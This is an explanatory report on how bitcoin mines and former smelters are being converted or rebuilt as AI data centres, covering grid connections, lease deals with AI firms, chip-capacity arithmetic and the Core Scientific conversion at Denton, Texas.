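# Converting cryptocurrency mines and industrial sites into AI data centres

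## What does an AI data centre need that a bitcoin mine or factory already has?

Bitcoin miners and metal producers can use as much electricity as a small city, so their sites already have high-capacity power lines. Since 2024, many of these companies have leased or sold sites to firms that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI firms install their chips in the existing buildings, but more put up new buildings that use the old substation. In both cases, they are paying mainly for a large, working grid connection, because a new one can take years to get.

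### Bitcoin mines and cheap power

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a bank. Its transactions are recorded in a shared ledger, and computers around the world compete to add the next block of entries. The winner collects new coins plus fees. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes the competition as a guessing game. A computer takes the data of the proposed block, adds an arbitrary number and runs both through a formula that returns a string of characters. If the string begins with enough zeros, the block is valid, and everyone else can check it with one calculation. If not, the computer changes the number and tries again. The chance of winning depends on guesses per second, or hashrate. The network adjusts the difficulty to keep blocks about ten minutes apart however many machines take part, so miners compete for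 shares of a fixed prize.

People first mined bitcoin on ordinary processors and then on graphics cards. Since 2013 they have moved to ASICs, chips made for one task. A bitcoin ASIC can only mine, so an AI firm that takes over a mine cannot use the machines in it to train or run AI models.

The AI firm wants the site's electricity supply. One recent water-cooled mining machine draws about 5.3 kilowatts (kW), and a large mine runs tens of thousands of machines. Electricity is a mine's main running cost, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The agency's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) lists places where miners found cheap power: underused power plants, hydroelectric dams, a nuclear station in Pennsylvania, and gas wells that would otherwise burn off their waste methane. Miners could go almost anywhere because a mine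 needs no customers nearby. After China banned mining in 2021, much of the business moved to the United States, whose share of world bitcoin mining rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% two years later. Miners had already reused a smelter's grid connection before the AI boom. Two of the largest American mines, each with a possible demand of up to 500 megawatts (MW), stand on the site of a former aluminium smelter at Rockdale, Texas.

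Mining has also become a harder way to earn money from a connection, which gives a mine's owner good reason to look for a tenant. The reward halves roughly every four years, most recently in April 2024, when it fell from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoin per block. At the prices the Congressional Research Service quotes, the new coins in a block were worth about $400,000 just before that cut and about $222,000 in March 2026. The network's hashrate also grew more than thirtyfold from March 2018 to March 2026, so any given machine now wins a much smaller share of the rewards.

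### Why AI needs so much power in one place

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing used to train the leading models grows about fivefold a year. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so builders pack them close together. A cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kW, against about 10 kW for a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Developers can split a training run between distant sites, but the links add points of failure, and Epoch AI expected training at single sites to remain the norm for about two years. Developers are therefore building campuses with very large power needs. Stargate Abilene in Texas, built for OpenAI, will need about as much electricity as Seattle.

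Distance from users matters much less. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. An AI campus can therefore sit in the same remote places that suited miners.

Power is scarce enough that the industry measures data centres in megawatts instead of floor area. *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, compares 100 MW to the demand of 75,000 homes. It also quotes an energy consultant who said that a data centre takes one to two years to build but three or more to get power, and that some projects never get it. These delays, as they stood in mid-2024, explain why AI firms began to look at land that already had a power supply.

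### From the transmission line to the chip

Utilities send power over long distances at high voltage because this wastes less of it. For the same power, ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current, and losses in a wire grow with the square of the current, so they fall to a hundredth. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, trace the route from there:

- A transmission line, typically at 138, 230 or 345 kilovolts (kV), reaches the edge of the site.
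- A substation with large transformers lowers the voltage to between 11 and 33 kV.
- Switchgear, meaning cabinets of breakers and meters, divides the power among the buildings.
- Smaller transformers beside each hall bring it down to 415 volts.
- One branch then feeds the cooling. The other runs through a bank of batteries to the computers, where power supplies and regulators lower the voltage again for the chips.

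The batteries last five to ten minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start if the grid fails.

Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in 2024 delivery took more than a year. A campus that needs 150 MW might use two, or three to have a spare.

A bitcoin mine already has nearly the same power line, substation and on-site distribution as an AI data centre, but it lacks much else that an AI tenant expects. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a study for an association of grid engineers, describes a typical mine as having a transmission line, a transformer that steps the power down to a voltage such as 34.5 kV, and further transformers that supply the machines at 416/240 volts. Most miners don't buy backup batteries or generators, because both would add to costs and a mine can simply stop for an hour. The building may be a plain warehouse or a row of containers,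 with cooling meant for less demanding equipment.

A smelter or closed factory has the upper part of the power chain, such as high-voltage lines and a substation, but little else that an AI data centre needs. In February 2026, for example, the bitcoin mining company TeraWulf announced that it had bought the plant at Hawesville, Kentucky, where Century Aluminum stopped production in 2022. According to The Energy Mag's *Terawulf Adds 1.5 GW to AI Power Portfolio* (2026), the purchase included about 480 MW of available power, a live substation, several high-voltage lines and more than 250 acres of buildable land.

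A grid connection is partly equipment and partly an agreement with a utility to let the site draw a stated load, and the agreement may not outlive the factory. TeraWulf had to arrange a new electricity supply for its Kentucky site. In an energy plan submitted to the state in August 2026, the company said it had signed a supply contract in March, which the Kentucky Public Service Commission was still reviewing. The local power cooperative will buy the energy on the regional wholesale market and pass on the cost, and TeraWulf will pay for any upgrades to the transmission equipment.

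The contract also makes the data centre's supply interruptible, so the utility may cut it when the grid is under strain, before cutting customers with firm service. Firm supply is power the utility must deliver at all times. Miners often accept interruptions, and some earn money from them. An AI tenant may have to pay for backup power, so two connections with the same number of megawatts can differ a good deal in value.

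### Conversion, rebuild and new build

News reports tend to call any move from mining or metal into AI a "conversion", even when a mining company builds on fresh land. Three different things go under that name:

- **Conversion:** AI chips go into an existing building.
- **Rebuild:** a new building goes up behind an existing grid connection.
- **New build:** a new site gets a new connection.

Hawesville is a rebuild that keeps the smelter's transmission equipment. TeraWulf expects to spend $3.5-4.0 billion on data centre buildings and permanent infrastructure there, and its tenant, the AI developer Anthropic, will spend roughly $10 billion more on computing equipment. Stargate Abilene is a new build on 875 acres, with its own gas-fired generation at first and more grid power later. Some projects fall between the two. If an owner enlarges an old connection, it may have to wait as long for the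 extra megawatts as it would at a new site.

### From megawatts to chips

Companies quote a site's power capacity in two ways. Utility capacity is the power the site may draw from the grid, and IT capacity is what remains for the computers after cooling, electrical losses and reserve. AI leases are usually based on IT capacity. Hawesville has 482 MW of utility capacity and about 370 MW of IT capacity, or 77% as much.

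Engineers measure part of this gap with power usage effectiveness, which is the energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computers use. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.56 and a figure of 1.09 for Google, while some miners report 1.04. At 1.04, a mine that draws 100 MW delivers about 96 MW to its machines. The same connection divided as at Hawesville would leave about 77 MW for AI computers, so a mine's headline capacity is a poor guide to the AI capacity that could replace it.

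Estimates of how many AI chips a site can power usually use Nvidia's H100, although newer models have overtaken it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. At that rate, 100 MW would power roughly 77,000 chips.

Other estimates differ, largely because they count different equipment. The chip alone draws 700 watts. The research firm SemiAnalysis adds about 575 watts per chip for the rest of the server, which gives nearly the same 1.3 kW. Storage and networking bring its total to about 150 MW for 100,000 chips, or 1.5 kW each. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce limits on AI computing, rounds to 1 kW.

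| Power per H100 | Source of the figure | H100s in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kW | Koopmanschap and Barten, rounded | 100,000 |
| 1.3 kW | Scher and Thiergart, close to chip plus server | 77,000 |
| 1.5 kW | SemiAnalysis, with storage and networking | 67,000 |

The 1.3 and 1.5 kW figures exclude cooling, so they apply to IT capacity. If the 100 MW is utility capacity and the same share of it goes to IT as at Hawesville, the site could power about 59,000 chips instead of 77,000.

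Newer chips do more computing per watt, so analysts count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100, whatever hardware supplies it. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, though the pace may have changed since. If that pace held for two years, the same 100 MW would support about 2.6 times as much computing, or nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents. An estimate of a site's computing power based on its megawatts but not the age of its chips could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

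### What outsiders can find out

Observability here means how well people outside a project can tell what is happening at a site. It involves four questions, and answering one may help little with the others.

Outsiders can usually tell whether a site of this scale exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, notes that public satellite images already show the transmission lines that serve aluminium smelters and desalination plants. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, though they base the figure on a single open analysis and assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

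**Does it hold AI chips?** This is harder to tell. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and think they may not always distinguish data centres from other industry. The best clue is probably the cooling equipment, which has to stand outdoors. Electricity records are also ambiguous, because a steady 10 MW draw could equally come from a bitcoin mine, a smelter or a paper mill.

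The arithmetic above converts power into a range for the number of chips, and knowing the type of chip narrows that range.

Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know who uses a data centre, even when its location is public. Most leading AI chips, meanwhile, have a known owner but are missing from Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million of these chips to the company that owns them, but its catalogue accounted for only 15% of the chips.

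Hawesville is easy to observe in nearly every respect, because a listed company needed a regulated utility and had to explain its plans to the state. Sites where nobody has to explain their plans are more worrying. A new AI campus needs a power line, a substation and a lot of additional electricity, and an observer could notice any of these before the chips arrive. An old mine or smelter has had its line and substation for years, and heavy consumption there is normal, so reusing it may give less warning than building a new site. The difference should depend on the kind of reuse. A rebuild still requires a large construction site, with 800 to 1,000 workers expected at Hawesville, but a conversion could leave little to see from outside except new cooling equipment.

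## How much capacity has been leased, where, and how much of it is running?

By December 2026 bitcoin miners had signed AI contracts worth nearly $160 billion, but only a small part of the capacity was running. A count from late July implies that about 600 MW of roughly 5,000 MW was running then. Most of the rest is due in 2027 and 2028.

### From one contract to a deal a week

Core Scientific, then the fourth-largest miner by hashrate, signed the first big contract on 3 June 2024. It agreed to house chips for 12 years for CoreWeave, an AI host (a company that runs AI chips for others). Other miners had a reason to follow because investors valued some data centre companies much more highly than miners. According to *Bitcoin Miners' AI Arbitrage Play to Boost Revenue*, an analysis from that summer by the investment firm VanEck, miners were valued at about $4.5 million per megawatt of installed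 capacity, and some data centre companies at more than $30 million.

Large technology companies began backing or signing these deals in 2025. In August, TeraWulf leased a data centre in western New York to the AI host Fluidstack for $3.7 billion, and Google guaranteed part of the deal. Fortune (2025) reported a similar arrangement between Google and the miner Cipher in September. Sandmark's *Bitcoin Miners' AI Deals Top $100bn, Filling Void Left by Mining Revenue* lists Microsoft's five-year contract with IREN, worth about $9.7 billion.

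By July 2026 analysts at the brokerage Bernstein were recording a new deal every week. Applied Digital, TeraWulf and Hut 8 held $89.7 billion of the $133 billion in leases, according to Bernstein figures in Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026). Riot Platforms had only $600 million at that point, but in November it signed a single lease worth about $28 billion.

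### Why miners switched

The halving of April 2024 had already squeezed miners when the bitcoin price began to fall from its record of roughly $126,000 in October 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Riot mined 1,637 bitcoin, 16% more than a year before, but its mining revenue fell from $160.8 million to $116 million because the average price had dropped from $114,361 to $70,855. These Riot figures come from 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

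Riot still made money on each coin, which cost it $39,265 to mine before depreciation. But bitcoin was trading near $56,000 in early December, and the next halving, due in early 2028, would double Riot's cost per coin to about $78,500 if nothing else changed. The real effect should be milder, because other miners would probably shut down first and leave a larger share for those who stayed.

Hut 8 appears to be clearing a working mine to make room for the tenant in its lease of 1 December 2026, which allows a fairly direct comparison between mining and rent. Hut 8 told American Bitcoin, a mining company it controls, to remove machines that use about 200 MW and produce 14.9 EH/s, according to Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026).

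The whole network averaged about 903 EH/s in early August, so those machines would win about 1.65% of all blocks. Miners receive some 164,000 new coins a year, of which the mine would earn around 2,700. At $60,000 each, these would bring in about $163 million a year before paying for electricity. If the mine's costs were like Riot's, about $56 million would remain. Hut 8 expects the AI lease to bring in an average of $400 million a year after operating expenses.

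The landlord has to spend much more to earn that rent. Hut 8 has not published a construction cost, but VanEck estimates that new construction costs $10-12 million per megawatt. At the top of that range, 200 MW would cost $2.4 billion, equal to six years of the expected income. Hut 8 will also pay American Bitcoin about $243 million over three years to vacate the space. The lease still looks better than mining on these numbers, mainly because the rent does not depend on the bitcoin price.

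Some miners plan to stop mining altogether. TeraWulf intends to do so by the next halving, and Core Scientific's chief executive expects to devote the company's entire power portfolio to data centre tenants within three years. IREN is keeping a shrinking mining operation alongside its AI business. *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI* (Daodu, 2026) indicates how far the shift had gone by November.

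### The main leases

The values below cover the initial term only. The last column classifies each entry as a conversion, rebuild or new build. Companies seldom use these words consistently, so several classifications are judgements based on the site's history.

| Miner and site | Tenant | IT capacity (MW) | Term (years) | Value | First delivery | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, several US sites | CoreWeave | 590 | 12 | Over $10bn | Running | Conversion and rebuild |
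| IREN, Childress, Texas | Microsoft | – | 5 | $9.7bn, including use of chips | – | Rebuild |
| Cipher, Black Pearl, Texas | Amazon Web Services | 300, possibly utility capacity | 15 | Nearly $5.5bn | Rent began in Q3 2026 | Rebuild |
| Cipher, Barber Lake, Texas | Fluidstack | – | 20 | $9.1bn | Halls due by end of 2026 | New build |
| Core Scientific, five sites | AMD | About 530 | 15 | Over $14bn | First half of 2027 | Conversion or rebuild |
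| CleanSpark, Sandersville, Georgia | – | – | 20 | $6.6bn | Q4 2027 | Rebuild |
| Riot, Rockdale, Texas | Unnamed AI lab | 191 | 20 | $9.1bn | – | Conversion or rebuild |
| Riot, Corsicana, Texas | Same AI lab | 910 | 15 | About $28bn | September 2027 | Rebuild |
| Hut 8, River Bend, Louisiana | Fluidstack | 245 | 15 | $7bn | – | New build |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point, Texas | Unnamed company | 704, in two leases | 15 | $19.6bn | Q3 2027 | New build |
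| Hut 8, unnamed site | Unnamed AI developer | About 140, from 200 MW of utility capacity | 18 | $7.2bn | Q2 2027 | Conversion or rebuild |
| Bitdeer, Tydal, Norway | – | – | 16 | $4.7bn | End of 2026 | Probably conversion |

The terms for AMD, CleanSpark and Bitdeer come from Bizouati-Kennedy's *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (2026). The Amazon figures come from Asianet Newsable, and the length and value of the Barber Lake lease come from NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). The law firms that worked on the deals published the terms for River Bend (Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8*, 2025) and Rockdale (Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*).

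Some of the capacity that miners have leased for AI is at sites that were never mines. In July, Hut 8 (2026) reported 949 MW of contracted IT capacity, nearly a fifth of the roughly 5,000 MW in Bernstein's count. All of it is at River Bend and Beacon Point, which Hut 8 calls greenfield campuses, meaning that it is building them on undeveloped land. Any total for miners' AI leases therefore overstates how much mining infrastructure AI firms are reusing.

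Riot's lease at Corsicana, on 332 acres, is the largest in the table. Riot will hand over 400 MW in September 2027, 200 MW in January 2028 and 310 MW in July 2028. The lease brings Riot's total contracted IT capacity to 1,151 MW, which includes the lease at Rockdale, where Riot mines on the old smelter site, and a smaller contract with the chip designer AMD.

Hut 8's December lease is smaller but more relevant to reuse, because it uses power that already reaches the site. The company has not named the tenant or the location, but CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026) notes that another outlet reported the location as River Bend.

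Hut 8's Vega mine fits better. Hut 8 says Vega has 205 MW of capacity and room for about 15 EH/s, almost exactly what American Bitcoin must remove. Vega also has liquid cooling built for up to 180 kW per rack, more than enough for a rack of recent AI chips. This evidence is circumstantial, and Hut 8 has not confirmed that Vega is the site.

The rent suggests that tenants pay more for power that is already working. Hut 8 expects $400 million a year from 200 MW of utility capacity, or $2 million per megawatt. For the first phase of Beacon Point, it expects $655 million from roughly 500 MW, or $1.3 million per megawatt, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Surges 30% After Landing Second AI Data Center Lease* (2026). The December lease is three years longer and its rent rises by 3% a year, which explains a little of the gap. The new site may also leave more of its power for computers, so it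 is hard to tell how much of the gap is a premium for speed.

### Who pays, who guarantees and who owns the chips

Most of these contracts are triple-net leases, in which the tenant pays tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so the owner spends very little of the rent on running the site. Riot expects to keep about 99% of its Corsicana rent as operating income, before financing costs. The base rent at River Bend rises by 3% each year, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Shares Jump 20% After $7B Fluidstack AI Data Center Lease* (2025).

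Tenants usually commit to paying whether or not they use the space. Riot's tenant owes rent on all 910 MW, and payments for each phase start no later than 60 days after Riot delivers the powered site. The tenant will also bear much of the construction cost, which Riot puts at about $6 million per megawatt. Riot will contribute $2 million of that, and a separate project loan should supply the other $4 million, which the tenant will repay in stages. If Riot cannot arrange the loan, the tenant must provide the money and recover it through lower rent.

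Headlines often include optional renewals in a lease's value. The first Beacon Point lease is worth $9.8 billion over 15 years, but could reach $25.1 billion if the tenant chooses to extend it three times.

A long lease is worth little if the tenant can't pay, and some AI hosts are young companies. Google's guarantees let lenders rely on its credit if Fluidstack fails. For TeraWulf's lease to Fluidstack, Google agreed to cover $1.8 billion and received 8% of TeraWulf's shares. It also backs the full initial lease term at River Bend, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026). VanEck estimates that a long triple-net lease to a tenant with a strong credit rating lets a miner raise money at about 6-10% a year.

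The landlord does not normally own the chips. *Hut 8 signs about $10 billion AI data center lease in Texas* (Sriram, 2026) reports that the Beacon Point tenant will install its own computing equipment. At River Bend, Hut 8 owns the site, Fluidstack leases it, Google guarantees the rent and Anthropic will use the capacity, according to *Hut 8 Signs 18-Year, $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (Faisal, 2026). Such arrangements are harder for outsiders to trace when the tenant is unnamed.

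Instead of leasing out space, IREN buys the chips and sells computing as a service, so its $9.7 billion from Microsoft pays for hardware as well as space and cannot be compared directly with a lease. The Block reports that customers' advance payments cover about 45% of the spending on chips for contracts IREN announced in July 2026.

The landlord has to keep the power on. AI customers typically pay for availability of 99.99% or better, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, and the landlord owes penalties if it falls short. Miners, by contrast, are used to earning credits for cutting their power consumption. Riot earned $24.7 million in such credits in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about a fifth of its mining revenue.

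### Signed and working capacity

The much-quoted figure of $114 billion comes from a review published on 18 August 2026 by Bizouati-Kennedy and colleagues at Sandmark, a business news outlet. They added up announcements and filings since June 2024 and concluded that miners had switched on about a quarter of the leased capacity. About $44 billion of the total came from four leases signed in the previous six weeks, none of which was expected to produce revenue before 2027.

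The share delivered was probably out of date by then, because it matches an estimate of about 25% in VanEck's *A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure* (2026), published on 16 June, before any of the four leases. Two of them, TeraWulf's with Anthropic and Core Scientific's with AMD, added 931 MW of signed capacity, none of it running yet. The list of recent leases also omits Hut 8's second lease at Beacon Point, signed in July and worth about $9.8 billion.

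Bernstein's 23 July estimate is lower, at around 600 MW delivered, or 12% of contracted IT capacity. New leases cannot explain the whole difference. If 600 MW had been 25% of the total in June, miners would have had only 2,400 MW under contract, and they did not sign another 2,600 MW in five weeks. The two firms must be counting different companies or defining capacity differently. Bernstein's percentage is safer to use because it comes with a figure in megawatts and a breakdown by company.

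At 1.3 kW per chip, 600 MW of IT capacity would power about 460,000 H100s, and the full 5,000 MW would power about 3.8 million. These are upper limits for H100s, because a landlord can deliver a hall before the tenant fills it.

More capacity has started operating since July. Core Scientific was billing customers for 485 MW in the third quarter, and its revenue from data centre tenants rose nearly 60% from the previous quarter to $215.4 million, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Cipher began receiving rent at Black Pearl. IREN said it would deliver 480 MW of AI capacity during 2026, though some of that may still be under construction.

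Signed capacity has grown quickly too. Adding Riot's two leases and Hut 8's latest to the August total gives about $158 billion in contracts. Those three leases and the AMD deal raise Bernstein's July capacity figure to about 6,800 MW. A quarter of that would be about 1,700 MW, and the companies' results do not suggest that miners have close to that much running. Riot, with $38 billion under contract, collected only $7.7 million in base rent in the third quarter.

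Analysts disagree about how much of the backlog miners will deliver on time. Bernstein sees a pattern of on-time delivery, which it credits to the miners' experience with construction and electrical equipment. VanEck is more cautious. It estimates that miners are about $50 billion short of the money they need in the near term, and warns that missed deadlines could do lasting damage to share prices. Both firms have a stake in the answer, because Bernstein recommends the sector to investors and VanEck says it may own shares in the companies it discusses.

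The early record is of limited use here because the capacity now earning money came from the first contracts, before so many miners were trying to build at once. Permits are also becoming harder to get in some places. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on new permits for data centres above 50 MW.

### What happened to bitcoin's hashrate

The bitcoin network's hashrate peaked near 1,085 EH/s in October 2025 and averaged about 903 EH/s in the first two weeks of August 2026, a fall of roughly 17%. Bizouati-Kennedy treats this as a sign of the move to AI, but that move probably explains only part of the fall.

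American Bitcoin's departing machines use about 13.4 MW per EH/s. At that rate, the lost 182 EH/s would have used about 2,400 MW, or more if miners retired older, less efficient machines first. At Hut 8's ratio of IT to utility capacity, the 600 MW of AI capacity delivered by July would need perhaps 850 MW from the grid. Even if all of that had displaced mining, it would explain only about a third of the fall.

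Miners clear some sites long before an AI tenant moves in, which raises the share due to AI, but some of the delivered capacity never replaced a mine, which lowers it. The bitcoin price probably mattered more. By late July it had dropped about 48% from its record, and owners of inefficient machines switch them off when the coins they mine no longer cover the electricity bill.

Mining machines can also move to another site, so switching a site to AI need not cause a lasting loss of hashrate. American Bitcoin is keeping its fleet and plans to run it where power is cheaper, according to Reuters' *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026).

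### Conversions outside the United States

The Nordic countries have the clearest examples, though most are much smaller than those in Texas. Bitdeer's $4.7 billion lease at Tydal in Norway is the exception. Its first phase is due by the end of 2026 and should start earning sooner than any other lease signed that summer. Nscale, a British AI host that grew out of the mining company Arkon Energy, runs a hydropowered site of about 30 MW at Glomfjord, also in Norway. That site is much smaller than Corsicana, but 30 MW of IT capacity could still power around 23,000 H100s.

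At its site in Boden, northern Sweden, HIVE Digital mined ether, a cryptocurrency that people produced with graphics processors until its network abandoned mining in 2022. Graphics processors can also run AI models, so HIVE could reuse some of its old hardware. It now buys newer chips for AI, and in June 2026 it signed a three-year computing contract worth $220 million.

How many more sites could be converted depends on where the mines are, and data on their locations are poor. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's last worldwide map, for January 2022, showed the United States with 37.8% of mining power, China with about 21% despite its ban, Kazakhstan with 13%, Canada with 6.5% and Russia with just under 5%. The centre's 2025 survey of mining companies put the American share at about 75%, but the respondents accounted for only about half of the network and many were North American.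 The true American share probably lies between the two figures.

Kazakhstan, Bhutan and Paraguay all have cryptocurrency mines, but an AI firm would find them harder to use than a site in Texas. Export rules are the most obvious obstacle in Kazakhstan. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to Kazakhstan and some other countries, but not to Paraguay or Bhutan. It has changed its chip rules several times since, so a project that takes years to build carries some risk in all three countries.

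Unreliable electricity is another problem. Kazakhstan cut miners off from its grid during a shortage in early 2022. Bhutan relies on hydropower and imports electricity from India in winter, when its rivers run low. An AI host that has promised 99.99% uptime cannot shut down for a season as a miner can. All three countries are also landlocked, so their international fibre connections have to cross a neighbouring country. This matters less for training a model than for serving customers, but tenants generally want more than one route.

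Paraguay looks the most promising of the three. It has surplus hydropower from the Itaipú dam, and HIVE already mines there. A developer would still have to persuade lenders to finance a 15-year project under Paraguayan law, probably without a guarantor like Google. Smaller projects in which the operator buys its own chips, as HIVE does, seem more likely there than a campus as large as Corsicana.

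## What is kept and what is rebuilt when a mine becomes an AI data centre?

When a bitcoin mine becomes an AI data centre, the owner usually keeps the grid connection, the substation and the land, and replaces most of the equipment between the substation and the chips. Some owners keep the building too, but they have to refit it almost completely.

Power lines and large transformers work equally well for a mine or an AI data centre. Hut 8, for example, first planned its Beacon Point campus in Texas for bitcoin mining. In the *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Asher Genoot said the company could develop the site before it had an AI customer because a mine could always use the power.

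| Part | Typical mine | What an AI tenant needs | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Often hundreds of megawatts, partly interruptible | Similar or larger, with firm supply or backup | Kept, sometimes enlarged |
| Substation and main transformers | Present | Similar, with spare capacity | Kept, often extended |
| Wiring and transformers near the halls | One route to each row of machines | Duplicate routes | Mostly replaced |
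| Land | Room for the machines | More room for halls, cooling and generators | Kept, often enlarged |
| Building shell | Warehouse or containers | Closed hall with controlled air | Refitted or demolished |
| Floor | Carries light shelving | Carries cabinets of more than a tonne, plus pipes | Strengthened or new |
| Cooling | Usually outside air and fans | Liquid piped to the chips | Replaced |
| Backup power | Usually none | Batteries and generators | Added |
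| Fibre | A modest link | Several high-capacity routes | Added or upgraded |
| Security | Basic | Strict control of access | Upgraded |

Individual sites vary, and companies disclose much more about power than about floors or security.

### Power and land

A miner may control a grid connection without owning much of the equipment. Core Scientific's annual report for 2025, its *Form 10-K*, describes dedicated substations, some owned by the company and others by the local utility or the power supplier. The company also leases the land at its Texas sites. An AI tenant there is paying largely for Core Scientific's rights to use the land and draw the power.

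Converted sites often need more power than those rights provide. Core Scientific has a 300 MW mine at Pecos, Texas, and has secured another 300 MW and more than 200 acres there, according to BriefGlance's *Core Scientific Bets Big on AI*. It eventually wants to reach 1,500 MW, five times what the existing connection provides.

The main transformers can stay, but the equipment after them usually has to change. A miner can supply a row of machines through a single power route, because a fault there loses only some guesses. A fault in an AI hall can stop a training run that uses thousands of chips, so the tenant wants a second route that can take over.

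The owner therefore still has to order a lot of electrical equipment. Core Scientific gives delivery times of 12 to 18 months or more for high-voltage transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems. A mine's substation may spare the owner one of those orders, but not the others.

### Buildings, floors and cooling

Core Scientific says ordinary racks draw about 5-15 kW each and AI racks draw 50 kW or more, with a growing number above 100 kW. Air can cool ordinary racks, but AI racks would need impractically large volumes of it.

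Air that warms by 15°C as it passes through a rack removes about 18 kW for each cubic metre per second of flow, so a 10 kW rack needs roughly half a cubic metre per second and a 100 kW rack needs 5.5. Water that warms by the same amount removes 100 kW at only 1.6 litres per second. AI halls therefore pipe liquid to metal plates on the chips and use air for the parts that produce less heat.

Miners have experience with dense loads. Nineteen water-cooled mining machines drawing 5.3 kW each would use about 100 kW, as much as an AI rack. Mines that already use liquid cooling, such as Hut 8's Vega, should be easier to adapt.

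An ordinary air-cooled mine is harder to convert. Its walls have large openings so that fans can draw outside air straight through the machines, but an AI hall needs closed walls and clean air. The owner also has to find room for pipes, pumps and outdoor equipment that releases the heat. If the walls, floor, wiring and cooling all need work, it may be simpler to demolish the building.

Owners have differed on whether to reuse a mine's buildings. At Rockdale, Riot refitted an existing building for AMD. At Pecos, Core Scientific is building a new hall with precast concrete walls. Hut 8 had not converted any of its mines by May 2026, when Genoot told investors that all the mines' capacity was still available.

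### Backup power, fibre and security

A mine that switches off for two hours a week, when electricity is expensive, runs 98.8% of the time, while AI leases typically call for 99.99%. To reach that level, the landlord has to add batteries, generators and enough spare cooling that a failed pump doesn't shut down the hall. Nangeng Zhang, chief executive of the mining machine maker Canaan, told Bizouati-Kennedy that an AI data centre "must be available when the customer needs it".

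The law can be another reason to install generators. According to Core Scientific, a June 2025 Texas law requires sites that draw more than 75 MW either to keep backup generation or to be able to cut their load in a grid emergency. Cutting the load is easy for a miner but expensive for an AI tenant.

A mine sends and receives very little data, so a modest internet link is enough. An AI tenant has to move large datasets and serve customers, and usually wants separate fibre routes in case one fails. Some mines are well placed for conversion. Bitcoin Magazine reports that Riot's Rockdale site came with fibre, a dedicated water supply and a 700 MW grid connection.

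Companies publish few details about security, but tenants care about it because the equipment is so valuable. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) estimates that the AI data centre on Core Scientific's former mining site at Denton, Texas, cost $9.9 billion including its chips, or about $38 million per megawatt of IT capacity.

### How Core Scientific converted Denton

The best-documented large conversion is in Denton, north of Dallas. Core Scientific built a mine there in 2021, then stopped construction in 2022 when it filed for bankruptcy. In November 2024 the city council approved changes to the site's land lease and power agreement. The site grew from 31 to 78 acres and its power from 297 to 394 MW, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Converts Denton Bitcoin Mine to HPC, Secures Expansion Capacity* (2024).

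Core Scientific registered the building work with the state that month. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists a 478,685-square-foot renovation to "convert bitcoin mining buildings into data centers" and add a new office building. The company estimated the cost at $635 million and expected to finish in December 2025.

Converting Core Scientific's sites into AI data centres involved a good deal of demolition. Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that the company had kept mining buildings and infrastructure on its books at their old value after committing to demolish them for the conversions. Because of this error, its audit committee decided in February 2026 that investors should no longer rely on its accounts from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025.

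In an amended quarterly report, Core Scientific put the overstatement at about $127.3 million as of March 2025. That sum covers every site where the company made the mistake, so Denton's share is unclear. But a company that was only replacing machines would have had far less to write off.

The construction delays also suggest heavy building work. The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025), citing a Wall Street Journal article, reported that rain and wind in the summer of 2025 stopped contractors from pouring concrete and delayed the project by about 60 days. Installing new racks on an existing floor would have depended less on the weather. Later design changes to some of CoreWeave's data centres added to the delays.

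Epoch AI used satellite images and company statements to track the site's progress. The first 8 MW of AI capacity started running in May 2025, and three buildings had 67 MW by the end of the year. The total reached 131 MW in early March 2026 and 262 MW by July, when seven buildings were operating and no construction was visible.

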